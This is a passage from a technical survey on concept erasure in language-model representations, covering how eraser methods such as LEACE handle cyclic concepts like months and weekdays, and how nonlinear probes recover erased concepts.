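The class covariances do differ here. Along the axis through the solstices, the variance is 0.82 for the solstice class and 0.18 for the equinox class, and these values are reversed along the other axis. An eraser that uses covariances can therefore detect the label. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) follows LEACE with a step that projects out the two leading directions in which the class covariances differ. On this circle those two directions span the whole plane, so the step would erase all information about the date along with the label.

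The label "even or odd month" gets past this step too. Even months form a regular hexagon, and odd months form the same hexagon turned by 30 degrees. Both have their mean at the centre and the same variance in every direction. The label alternates around twelve points, so it is proportional to cos 6θ, which is uncorrelated with every lower harmonic. Polynomials of degree five or less in x and y contain only lower harmonics, so each has the same average over even months as over odd ones. A polynomial probe of such a degree cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant. In degree six, one suffices:

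cos 6θ = 32x⁶ − 48x⁴ + 18x² − 1.

The best linear threshold classifies only seven of the twelve months correctly as even or odd, because a straight cut separates a run of consecutive months from the rest, and a run contains at most one more even month than odd ones.

How well parity is hidden depends on the representation. The number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J has a separate component with period two, cos πa, which a linear probe can read and LEACE can remove. But removing it would not erase parity, because the helix also contains c = cos(πa/5), from its circle of period ten, and parity can be computed from c using the identity cos πa = 16c⁵ − 20c³ + 5c.

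### The angle as a single number

Suppose we code the angle θ as a single number between −π and π and erase it with LEACE. The covariance of θ with cos θ is zero, because cosine has the same value at θ and −θ, and its covariance with sin θ is 1. LEACE therefore removes only sin θ. The remaining coordinate, cos θ, still determines |θ| exactly, so only the sign of θ is lost.

A regression test for θ would not detect the information left in cos θ, even with a nonlinear probe. Given cos θ, the angle is equally likely to be |θ| or −|θ|. These average to zero, so the best prediction under squared error is always zero, and an MLP trained to predict θ would explain none of its variance. An MLP trained to predict |θ|, or to classify angles into bins, would detect this information.

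Weekdays numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday behave the same way. The eraser keeps the axis through Thursday, the middle of the numbering. It merges Monday with Sunday, Tuesday with Saturday, and Wednesday with Friday, and leaves 1.95 of the original 2.81 bits. Numbering the days from Sunday carries the same information but puts Wednesday in the middle, so the eraser merges different pairs.

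*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a rank-one edit that removed a single number, a measure of spatial extent, from the model's token-averaged representation. Within one attention sub-layer, linear probes could read this number almost as well as without the edit. One direction clearly did not hold all the information, but the measurements do not establish whether the network recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

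### Curves with several harmonics

Real representations of cyclic concepts are rarely plain circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. They found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that word embeddings learned from such statistics consist of pairs cos kθ and sin kθ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval, the radius of the k-th circle is proportional to

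1/√(1 + σ²π²k²)

when there are many evenly spaced words, where σ measures how slowly the decay happens. The second circle is then always at least half as large as the first. The proof covers word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also matched the activations of a large language model.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the first two harmonics for the months of the year, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The first four principal components matched the two predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled. In three dimensions, the combination of the two circles looks saddle-shaped.

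The second harmonic changes most of the results for the plain circle. Let the representation contain cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, each with some non-zero scale, and return to the two halves of the year. The label has no second harmonic, so LEACE still removes only cos θ. But the product

sin θ · sin 2θ = 2 sin²θ cos θ

has the same sign as cos θ and therefore gives away the half of the year. Erasure was perfect on the plain circle, and now a quadratic probe recovers the whole bit.

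For the solstice label, the second harmonic makes cos 2θ available to linear probes, and LEACE removes it. A quadratic probe can still compute cos 2θ as cos²θ − sin²θ from the first circle, which LEACE leaves unchanged.

Erasure works no better when the angle is coded as a single number. LEACE removes one combination of sin θ and sin 2θ, but keeps cos θ and the combination sin θ + 2 sin 2θ, which equals sin θ (1 + 4 cos θ). A nonlinear probe can divide this by 1 + 4 cos θ to get sin θ, and so recover the complete angle, including its sign, except where cos θ is −¼.

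A circle projected onto a line overlaps itself almost everywhere. A curve projected onto a plane usually crosses itself at only a few points, and in three or more dimensions it usually does not cross itself at all. Removing one direction from a curve that spans four or more dimensions therefore usually leaves all its points distinct. In practice, some points may end up so close together that noise makes them hard to tell apart.

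Erasing a label with k categories removes up to k − 1 directions, but never more than the dimension of the curve's span. A label that divides the circle into equal arcs therefore needs at least five arcs to remove all four dimensions of a curve with two harmonics. Erasing a label for the four seasons removes three dimensions and leaves sin 2θ, with θ measured from the middle of summer. Each value of sin 2θ occurs equally often in all four seasons, so it carries no information about the season. But it still separates the middle month of each season from the other two, and it keeps 1.58 of the 3.58 bits of information about the month. In this case, even a linear probe trained to predict the month would beat a constant guess.

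The table compares the labels on a plain circle and on a curve with a second harmonic, both without noise. The first four labels apply to the seven days, the next three to a continuous circle, and the last to the twelve months.

| Label | Bits in label | Directions removed, plain circle | Bits left, plain circle | Directions removed, two harmonics | Bits left, two harmonics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
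| Day, seven categories | 2.81 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Day, as (cos θ, sin θ) | 2.81 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.81 |
| Day, as a number from 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 1 | 1.95 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Weekend or working day | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| One half or the other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter or the rest | 0.81 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Nearer solstice or equinox | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even or odd month | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

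Only the label with a separate category for each day erases everything in both cases. Erasing the pair (cos θ, sin θ) fails on the second curve because the pair is uncorrelated with the second circle, where the seven days are also seven different points.

The same applies to curves with two ends. For historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive sinusoids whose frequencies are not whole numbers, and the curve again bends through many dimensions. On the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, erasing a label that separates short lines from long ones would remove one direction, and so would erasing the count coded as a single number. Either erasure would leave at least five of the curve's six main dimensions, which is probably enough to recover the count about as precisely as before.

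### The cost of removing a whole span

The safest label for a curved concept is thus one with which LEACE removes the curve's entire span. A separate category for each value does this, but can lead LEACE to remove more dimensions than necessary. For the 150 character counts, noise in the class means estimated from a finite sample would almost certainly make them span 149 dimensions. LEACE would remove all 149, although the curve spans far fewer.

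A more compact code for a cyclic concept lists the harmonics that the curve contains, such as (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) for the months. Erasure with this code removes four directions instead of up to eleven, but it works only if the list includes every harmonic in the curve. For the seven days, it removes no fewer directions, because three pairs of harmonics already span all six dimensions that seven points can span.

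Erasing a label with many categories can remove every dimension of a small representation. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used LEACE to remove each person's identity from representations of brain recordings. The study skipped every case with more people than the representation had dimensions, because erasure would have left nothing to analyse.

LEACE also removes every direction that covaries with the label, however weakly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the representation consists of four independent factors and the "label" is a set of four features that an expert might use. One feature is an exact copy of the first factor, and the others are noisy versions of the remaining three, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The cross-covariance has rank four, so exact erasure sends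 the whole representation to zero, including the two factors for which the expert's features explain only 9% of the variance.

Tello Ayala and colleagues instead remove only directions whose correlation with the label exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, their method keeps both weakly related factors, but linear guardedness no longer holds. This could be a bad tradeoff for a curved concept, since a higher harmonic may be weak and still be enough to identify every value.

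Language models have thousands of dimensions, so the damage from losing six or even a hundred depends on what else the model stores in them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that many other features may share the subspace spanned by a given set of features. They considered this less likely for the character count, because a model needs the count at nearly every token, which leaves less room for sharing. Their ablation supports this, since it mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks.

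Weekdays and months may be less separate from other concepts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on the periodic components that Llama uses for ordinary addition, and compared them with the subspaces that carry its answers to questions about months and weekdays. Components with periods of up to ten overlapped significantly with these subspaces, so erasing the full span of the months at the probed layer could also impair addition.

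The months also share their directions with other seasonal words. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all statistics on how often months occur together, the month embeddings still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the time of year. An eraser fitted to the months and applied to every token would probably remove some of those words' seasonal meaning. LEACE limits this loss by keeping whatever part of the deleted directions the other coordinates can predict, but it cannot keep information that exists only in those directions.

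## Experiments that recover erased concepts with nonlinear probes

Nonlinear probes can often recover a concept from a language model's representations after linear erasure, even when the concept has only two values. Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to representations from 13 language models and then trained small MLP probes on the erased representations. The probes predicted the gender of the person in a Bias in Bios biography with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. The amount recovered varies widely between models and concepts, and also depends on how researchers train and score the probe.

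### The recovery test

Researchers divide labelled inputs into training, validation and test sets. They run the inputs through the model, store the representations at one layer, and fit the eraser on the training set. They then apply the frozen eraser to all three sets and train a new probe on the edited training vectors with the true labels until its validation performance stops improving. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on the test set and compare it with that of a constant guess.

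The probe has to be trained on the edited vectors, since one trained on unedited vectors can fail simply because the edit moved them. Giving the probe the true labels makes the test strict, because it corresponds to an attacker with thousands of labelled examples that went through the same eraser.

Two mistakes can spoil the test without anyone noticing. One is to let parts of the same text into both the training and test data. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) avoids this by assigning each whole sequence to one set before splitting it into positions. The other is to edit one vector and probe a different one. In Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention, each block returns its own output separately from the sum of the earlier outputs, so storing only the sum gives the representation from one block earlier.

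### Leakage after LEACE and INLP

Avitan and colleagues ran the test on models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using each model's middle layer. For every model and concept, they used 7,200 training, 2,400 validation and 2,400 test examples. Besides gender, they erased a safety annotation on chatbot answers and a label for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe was a two-layer MLP with 128 hidden units. The table shows its accuracy after LEACE, on average and for two of the models.

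| Concept | Constant guess | Mean of 13 models | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 83.7% | 58.9% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% (mean) | 69.3% | 89.6% | 61.3% |

Averaged over all 39 combinations of model and concept, the probe scored 18.6 points above a constant guess after LEACE and 13.6 points above it after INLP. The INLP figure slightly understates the leakage, because Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage on the test set, among those that did not reduce accuracy on a second task too much.

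INLP erased sycophancy well but did badly on the other two concepts. In Mistral 7B, a nonlinear probe predicted sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE, but after INLP its accuracy was 0.3 points above a constant guess. For gender in the same model, the probe was 31.2 points above a constant guess after LEACE and 29.5 points above after INLP. INLP removes many more directions than LEACE, and for sycophancy these apparently included the ones a nonlinear probe depends on.

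After applying LEACE, Avitan and colleagues also projected out the two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differed most. Mean accuracy for sycophancy dropped to 56.3%, almost the level of a constant guess. This suggests that the information about sycophancy left by LEACE was mostly a difference in covariance, at least as far as this probe could detect. For gender, the same step lowered accuracy only to 68.7%, so most of the remaining information had a more complicated form. Avitan and colleagues remark that linear methods already solve sycophancy, which is true of INLP but not of LEACE alone.

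Leakage was smaller on CLIP vectors of the celebrity photographs in CelebA. Across 40 facial attributes, the MLP probe beat a constant guess by an average of 6.4 points after LEACE and 5.5 points after INLP. It was at most half a point above the constant guess on 16 attributes after LEACE and on 26 after INLP.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) compared several earlier erasers on BERT representations. The erasers were used to remove gender from Bias in Bios and race from two collections of tweets, where "race" means whether a tweet is written in African-American or Standard American English. After the most thorough of these erasers was applied, nonlinear probes still scored 8 points above chance for gender, and 9 and 12 points above chance for race in the two tweet collections. INLP was the only linear eraser compared,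 so probes must have scored at least that far above chance after it was applied.

When Akbari and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on the task the vectors were meant for, the gaps were 14 points for gender and 13 and 12 for race. This fine-tuning therefore did not make the unwanted concept easier to remove.

### Probes that miss information

LEACE did not fully erase gender from Gemma 3 12B, even though the table shows that the probe could not recover it at all afterward. When Avitan and colleagues also projected out the two covariance directions, the same kind of probe reached 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have failed to learn gender information that was still there. Another sign of poor training is that accuracy at predicting profession from this model rose by 3.5 points when LEACE deleted a direction.

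The probe trained for at most 200 steps. Avitan and colleagues used a probe with four times as many hidden units inside their eraser and trained it for 800 steps. The leakage figures are best read as lower bounds, because a stronger probe would probably find more leakage.

Akbari and colleagues trained a neural network to remove gender from BERT vectors in a single pass. MLP probes on its output did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, trained on the same vectors, reached about 80% accuracy. The MLPs had failed because the vectors were hard to train on, and after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, they did about as well as the support vector machine.

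Akbari and colleagues test every eraser with ten probes (three MLPs and seven support vector machines with different settings) and report the highest accuracy any probe reaches. Adding capacity to a single probe was less useful than using this mixed set. A five-hidden-layer MLP recovered less information about the erased concept, as did several random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

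The choice of probes may explain a disagreement about KRaM, a nonlinear eraser. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied it to BERT vectors of biographies and averaged the accuracy of five standard MLP probes. Gender accuracy was 56.4%, only 2.9 points above a constant guess. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and other erasers on such vectors, and even the best eraser left accuracy 8 points above a constant guess. The implementations and data splits also differed, but someone who saw only the first result would think that KRaM had removed nearly all the gender information.

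Reporting the best of many probes overstates accuracy, because the maximum of several noisy measurements is too high on average. With 2,400 test examples, picking the best of ten probes that perform at chance would raise the reported accuracy by up to about 1.5 points. Choosing the probe on the validation set and scoring only that one on the test set avoids this bias.

Akbari and colleagues also recommend checking the probe's accuracy on its own training data. A flexible probe can usually memorise training examples if the classes occupy different regions, however irregular the boundary. If it cannot fit the training data, the classes probably overlap. If it fits the training data perfectly but fails on new data, the training set may be too small.

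### Sample size, class balance and metric

Avitan and colleagues count a concept as erased if the probe's accuracy is within half a point of a constant guess. But with 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one point, so this criterion cannot reliably distinguish a leak of one point from no leak. The photograph experiments used only 300 test images per attribute, which gives a standard error of nearly three points for an evenly split attribute. Averages over many models or attributes are much more reliable than the individual results.

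Nonlinear probes also miss leakage when training sets are small, because they need more examples than linear probes to find a complicated boundary. The probes for photographs had 1,200 training images each. This may partly explain why the leakage from CelebA looks modest here, whereas He and colleagues' MLP attackers reached AUROCs near 0.9 on CelebA after LEACE.

The metric probably matters as well. Some facial attributes, such as baldness, are so rare that a probe can hardly beat the constant answer "no". LEACE and INLP both left a measured leakage of 0.0 points for baldness, but as with a short arc of a circle, plain accuracy can stay at the base rate while much of the information survives. AUROC depends only on whether the probe ranks bald people above others, so rarity does not hide a leak in the same way. (He and colleagues chose different models and attributes, so the two sets of results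 are not directly comparable.)

The baseline accuracy can differ even between similar datasets. In one of Akbari and colleagues' tweet collections, 63% of the tweets are in Standard American English, so a probe with 63% accuracy does no better than always guessing that dialect. The other collection is evenly split, so the same accuracy is 13 points above chance, which means the probe recovered some dialect information.

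Some researchers report description length instead of accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations and must learn the probe from the labels received so far. A longer description means the concept is harder to extract. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured both accuracy and description length for gender in the biographies after applying two nonlinear erasers that pass the vectors through a trained network.

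| Eraser | Probe accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 kilobits |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 kilobits |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 kilobits |

KRaM erases concepts better than FaRM when measured by probe accuracy, but worse when measured by description length. The two measures can disagree because a probe may learn a concept slowly and still predict it fairly well once trained.

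A long description may also mean that the probe learned poorly. Saillenfest and Lemberger's tweet dataset has 176,000 tweets, evenly divided by race, so sending all the labels without using the representations would take 176 kilobits. After FaRM, the description length was 335.8 kilobits. The probes must often have given high probability to the wrong label, presumably because they overfitted the first examples. Description length is therefore a poor estimate of how much information is left, though it is a useful measure of how much effort an attacker needs.

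### Nonlinear erasers that left more than linear ones

An eraser designed against nonlinear probes does not always beat a linear one. Akbari and colleagues point out in their paper's accompanying slides that some earlier nonlinear methods were worse than the linear method at removing gender from biographies.

Avitan and colleagues found similar cases for IGBP, an eraser that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each vector towards the probe's decision boundary. IGBP left an average of 9.4 points of leakage across the 39 language-model settings, less than either linear eraser. But it left 24.5 points for the safety label in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 15.4 for INLP and 7.9 for LEACE. On the photographs, it brought only 13 of the 40 attributes to the level of a constant guess, half as many as INLP.

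This is possible because IGBP bases each edit on a single trained probe. If that probe is poorly trained or uses only part of the information, the edit leaves the rest in place. LEACE computes exactly which directions to remove, so it always eliminates the differences between class means on the fitting data.

### Refitting a probe after removing one direction

Interpretability researchers often delete the single direction that a linear probe finds for a concept and check whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does not, they may conclude that the model never needed the concept. Jiang tested whether the deletion removes the concept from the layer, as this conclusion assumes.

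The experiments used five kinds of small network, including a transformer and Mamba, each with four layers and 128-dimensional representations. The networks learned three tasks. The first was to track whether the number of ones so far in a string is even or odd (parity). The second was to track which of six possible orders three objects are in as they are rearranged. The third was to track the nesting depth, from 0 to 10, of the current position in a string of brackets.

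Jiang tested five networks on three tasks, with four training runs of each combination. In 58 of the 60 cases, a linear probe refitted after the deletion came within 0.02 of its original accuracy, on a scale from chance to perfect. For parity in Mamba, the score was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. Deleting all the directions that a multiclass probe uses did not help either.

Jiang gives a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose the representation stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first copy. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second copy.

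In the (y, y) example, the class means differ along the diagonal, so mean projection would remove the diagonal and both copies of y with it. Jiang's test is therefore evidence against deleting a probe's own weight vector, as a single round of INLP does, but not against LEACE, whose guarantee covers refitted linear probes on the fitting data.

Jiang then ran INLP for up to 100 rounds, but in most cases linear probes could still recover the concept. For bracket depth, INLP removed 100 of the 128 dimensions in every network, and a new linear probe was still right 31 to 45% of the time, against 9% by chance. In one recurrent network, a linear probe still predicted parity with 86% accuracy. LEACE would need to remove only one direction for parity and at most ten for bracket depth. INLP did little better on pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, where it reduced probe accuracy to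 chance in 4 of 16 runs after removing up to 256 of 768 dimensions.

Even these incomplete erasures reversed the conclusion about what the networks rely on. On parity and the rearrangement task, deleting one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions INLP found reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

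In one run out of 60, INLP erased parity from Mamba's activations by removing 23 directions. A new linear probe then performed near chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may have used parity information in a nonlinear form, though a single run is weak evidence for this.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang also compares linear and MLP probes on intact activations. At the layers the paper focuses on, the MLP improved on the linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points, but the linear probes were already at least 99.2% accurate. In the case with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 99.21% to 99.96%, so the MLP removed nearly all of the remaining errors. The comparison shows that a linear probe is sufficient before erasure, as Oldfield and colleagues found for harmful prompts, but it does not test for nonlinear leakage afterwards.

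In an earlier layer of Mamba, the MLP probe was 6 points better than the linear probe at predicting bracket depth. Jiang suggests that the network first encodes part of the depth nonlinearly and that deeper layers make it linear. If so, a linear eraser fitted at the early layer could miss information that becomes linearly readable later.

### Cyclic concepts are missing from these tests

None of these experiments erases a weekday, a month or a number from a language model and then trains a nonlinear probe on the result. They treat gender, race, safety, sycophancy and each of the 40 facial attributes as having two values. Saillenfest and Lemberger also erased a three-class version of gender (male-biased, female-biased and neutral) from word vectors, but only with nonlinear erasers. Jiang's bracket depth comes closest to a number with many values, but the probes used after erasing it were all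 linear.

The figures for binary concepts do not carry over directly to a circle, because what LEACE removes from a circle depends on the label. Erasing a label with a category for each day of the week could remove the whole circle. A weekend label is more like the binary labels in these benchmarks, and erasing it could leave at least as much information for nonlinear probes to recover.

Avitan and colleagues report a sign of curvature in the sycophancy data. The direction that best separates the two classes near a given point often makes a large angle with the direction that best separates them overall. They also estimate that the representations have an intrinsic dimension of 34 to 53, far below the number of coordinates. But this estimate covers all the variation among the texts, so it does not show whether sycophancy itself lies on a curve.

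Researchers could test this directly with little more than the weekday prompts that Gupta and colleagues used with Llama-3.1-8B. They could erase the weekend label with LEACE and train an MLP to recover it. With realistic noise, the best possible probe using only the plane of the circle should reach a balanced accuracy between 0.63 and 0.85. They could then erase all seven categories and train the MLP to predict the day. This erasure would make the averages for the seven days coincide, so if the MLP still beat chance by more than sampling error could explain, the days' representations would have to differ in some other way, such as in how widely they scatter.

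## Erasers built against nonlinear probes

An eraser can stop every possible probe only if it gives the edited representations the same distribution in every class. LEACE equalises only the averages. Some later erasers also equalise covariances, averages in a larger feature space, or an estimate of the whole distribution. Others train a nonlinear probe and edit the features it detects.

Erasing whether a month is even or odd is a hard test for all of these erasers when the months lie on a plain circle, because polynomial probes of degree below six cannot lower a convex loss below that of a constant prediction. Yet the label is easy to erase by hand. January and February can be moved to their midpoint, March and April to theirs, and so on around the circle. Each of the six resulting points stands for one odd and one even month, so this removes parity while keeping 2.58 of the 3.58 bits about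 the month.

### Matching covariances

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the theorem behind LEACE to polynomial probes. A probe of degree N cannot beat a constant predictor under any convex loss if the average of every product of up to N coordinates is the same in all classes. The proof treats these products as extra coordinates and applies Jensen's inequality as before. For cross-entropy loss, the converse also holds.

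With N = 2, the classes need equal means and equal covariances. QLEACE, short for quadratic LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change. It applies a separate map to each class i:

T(h) = A_i(h − m_i) + m.

Here m_i is the class mean, m is the overall mean, and the matrix A_i transforms the class covariance into a target covariance that all classes share. In one dimension, the target standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations, weighted by class size, and A_i scales the class to match it.

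QLEACE needs the label of each input it edits, and the edit can reveal that label. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 in both of two equally common classes. The outer values occur 80% of the time in class A, and the inner values occur 80% of the time in class B, so before the edit the best guess of the class is right 80% of the time. The standard deviation is 1.84 in class A and 1.26 in class B, and the target is 1.55, so QLEACE multiplies class A by 0.84 and class B by 1.23. Class A now takes the values ±0.84 and ±1.69, and class B takes ±1.23 and ±2.46. No quadratic probe can beat a constant prediction, but a more flexible probe can identify the class every time.

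Quirke and Belrose saw this happen when they erased the class labels from image datasets and trained networks on the edited images. They measured difficulty by description length, which is greater when labels are harder to learn. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with normalised pixels.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free quadratic eraser | QLEACE |
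|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the classes much harder to learn for the MLP and for LeNet, a small convolutional network. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, learned them far more easily than it did from unedited images. In Quirke and Belrose's training runs with ConvNeXt and Swin, an image transformer, the loss stayed high for about 16 epochs and then fell sharply, eventually below the loss on unedited images. They call this backfiring. On another image dataset, even MLPs with two or three layers learned to use the information QLEACE had injected.

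Their label-free version, ALF-QLEACE, applies the same map to all inputs, so it cannot add label information to them. It first applies LEACE, then repeatedly finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average over classes and deletes the direction of greatest difference. Some quadratic information usually survives, because removing all of it could require deleting nearly every direction. ConvNeXt learned slightly more easily from the resulting images than from images edited by LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspect that deleting high-variance directions works like data augmentation, but a follow-up test was ambiguous.

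Both quadratic erasers leave the even and odd months unchanged because the two groups have the same covariance. An eraser that matched moments up to degree six would detect the difference, but a representation with 4,096 coordinates has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ distinct products of six coordinates.

### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

Kernels let erasers use such products without listing them. Kernelized concept erasure (KCE) runs R-LACE in a kernel's feature space, and kSAL does the same with SAL. Both prevent linear predictors from recovering the concept from the edited features.

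Akbari and colleagues point out that a predictor that is nonlinear in those features can still succeed. With a degree-six polynomial kernel on the twelve months, the classes' average features differ only in the direction of cos 6θ, so linear erasure removes that direction. The features cos θ and sin θ remain, and a probe can recompute cos 6θ from them. A Gaussian kernel has the same problem because it maps the twelve months to twelve linearly independent vectors, which remain distinct after one direction is removed. Linear erasure in feature space would guarantee independence if the features were approximately Gaussian, since zero covariance implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables, but twelve separate points are far from Gaussian.

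Protection against one kernel also does not carry over to others. Erasure with a degree-two kernel leaves the months unchanged, so a degree-six kernel probe still recovers their parity perfectly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* reports that no single kernel space contained all the gender information.

### Spreading classes out and matching their densities

FaRM and KRaM train a network to spread the representations within each class as widely as possible. They measure spread with the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits it takes to store the vectors at a fixed precision. KRaM uses a kernel in this measure. The training is meant to make every class fill the available space so that the classes overlap, but wide spread does not guarantee overlap. For example, the even months and the odd months are each already spread as evenly around the circle as six points can be, yet no even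 month coincides with an odd one.

Saillenfest and Lemberger measure overlap directly. Their eraser, LEOPARD, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the classes' average kernel features. The squared MMD between classes A and B is

(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. KCE lacks this guarantee because it edits the features, which then no longer correspond to any representation. LEOPARD edits the representation and then recomputes the features from it. It learns the edit, an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions, by gradient descent. On its own, the method had trouble with strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend running an orthogonal version of LEACE first.

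A projection can solve the months problem by mapping the circle onto the line that passes midway between January and February. January and February then land on one point, December and March on another, November and April on a third, and so on. Each point stands for one odd and one even month, so the projection hides parity completely and keeps 2.58 bits of information about the month. LEACE does not find this projection because the class means are already equal. A linear edit can therefore erase parity from a plain circle, but the right edit cannot be identified with a linear test.

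Whether gradient descent finds this projection depends on the kernel width σ. A common rule sets σ² to the average squared distance between points. With this width, the squared MMD is about 0.5 between the two halves of the year but 0.0000017 between even and odd months. Distinguishing so small a value from sampling noise would take roughly a million examples per class. Saillenfest and Lemberger sum five kernels with widths from one eighth to twice the usual value. The narrowest raises the squared MMD between even and odd months to 0.32. But in real activations, texts about the same month differ in many other ways, which makes narrow kernels less informative.

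The table gives their results for BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies. The LEOPARD rows include the LEACE step. A constant guess is right 53.5% of the time for gender and 33.5% for profession.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

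LEOPARD kept more information about profession than the networks did at a similar level of gender leakage. It did worse on tweets. With 15 dimensions left, probes recovered race with 57.2% accuracy and sentiment with 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for both FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections, which may have to delete many dimensions to remove a nonlinearly encoded concept. Because LEOPARD needs discrete classes to compare, they recommend FaRM or KRaM for continuous concepts, such as colour or position on a curve.

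### Obliviator and the HSIC

Obliviator, the eraser that Akbari and colleagues introduced, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The linear version of this quantity is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix, which is zero when LEACE's condition holds. HSIC replaces the representation and the label with their kernel features. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if representation and label are independent. From n examples, it can be estimated as

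trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K holds the similarities between representations, L holds those between labels, and H subtracts averages.

For two equally common classes with one-hot labels, HSIC is exactly one eighth of the squared MMD, so Obliviator and LEOPARD penalise nearly the same thing. Both penalties barely detect parity if the kernel is wide. Obliviator's edits, however, come from a small trained neural network, which can bend the space in ways that LEOPARD's projection cannot.

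Obliviator repeats two steps. First, it trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between the encoder's output and the unwanted label, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original representation, the encoder's input and, in the supervised version, the task label. Second, it finds functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the quantities worth keeping and not at all with the kernel features of the unwanted label. It computes these functions exactly by solving an eigenvalue problem, and their values become the next encoder's input.

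Akbari and colleagues needed the loop because a single encoder stalled before removing the concept. With the loop, the accuracy of the best of their ten probes fell to about chance for gender in biographies and race in tweets. On BERT vectors, unsupervised erasure of gender took 483 seconds, 324 of them spent lowering probe accuracy from 60% to chance. Obliviator also reduced the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates from 0.157 to 0.046.

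Erasing a concept reduces task accuracy more when the task is closely associated with the concept. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of each dialect among happy and sad tweets and erased race until probes predicted it with 55% accuracy. With equal shares, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute this larger drop to a biased estimate of HSIC caused by the skewed sample, but part of the drop is unavoidable because a sentiment classifier whose output is independent of dialect can be right at most 70% of the time on data with this skew.

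### Following a probe along the data manifold

Another group of erasers trains a probe and edits the representations to defeat it. If s(h) is the probe's score and g its gradient at h, IGBP's step towards the decision boundary is

h′ = h − s(h) g / ‖g‖²,

which would make the score exactly zero if the probe were linear.

Avitan and colleagues object that such a step can move a representation to a place where no natural text would put it and so damage other concepts. Their method, MANCE, allows movement only in directions in which nearby natural representations vary. In each round, it edits every representation h as follows:

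1. It finds the nearest neighbours of h among the unedited representations and applies principal component analysis to them. The leading directions approximate the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the manifold near h.
2. It computes the gradient of an MLP probe at h and projects it onto these directions. Directions in which the neighbours vary more get more weight. The result, scaled to length one, is a vector u.
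3. It subtracts λ(h·u)u from h. The factor λ is as large as possible without exceeding 64 or moving h by more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most.

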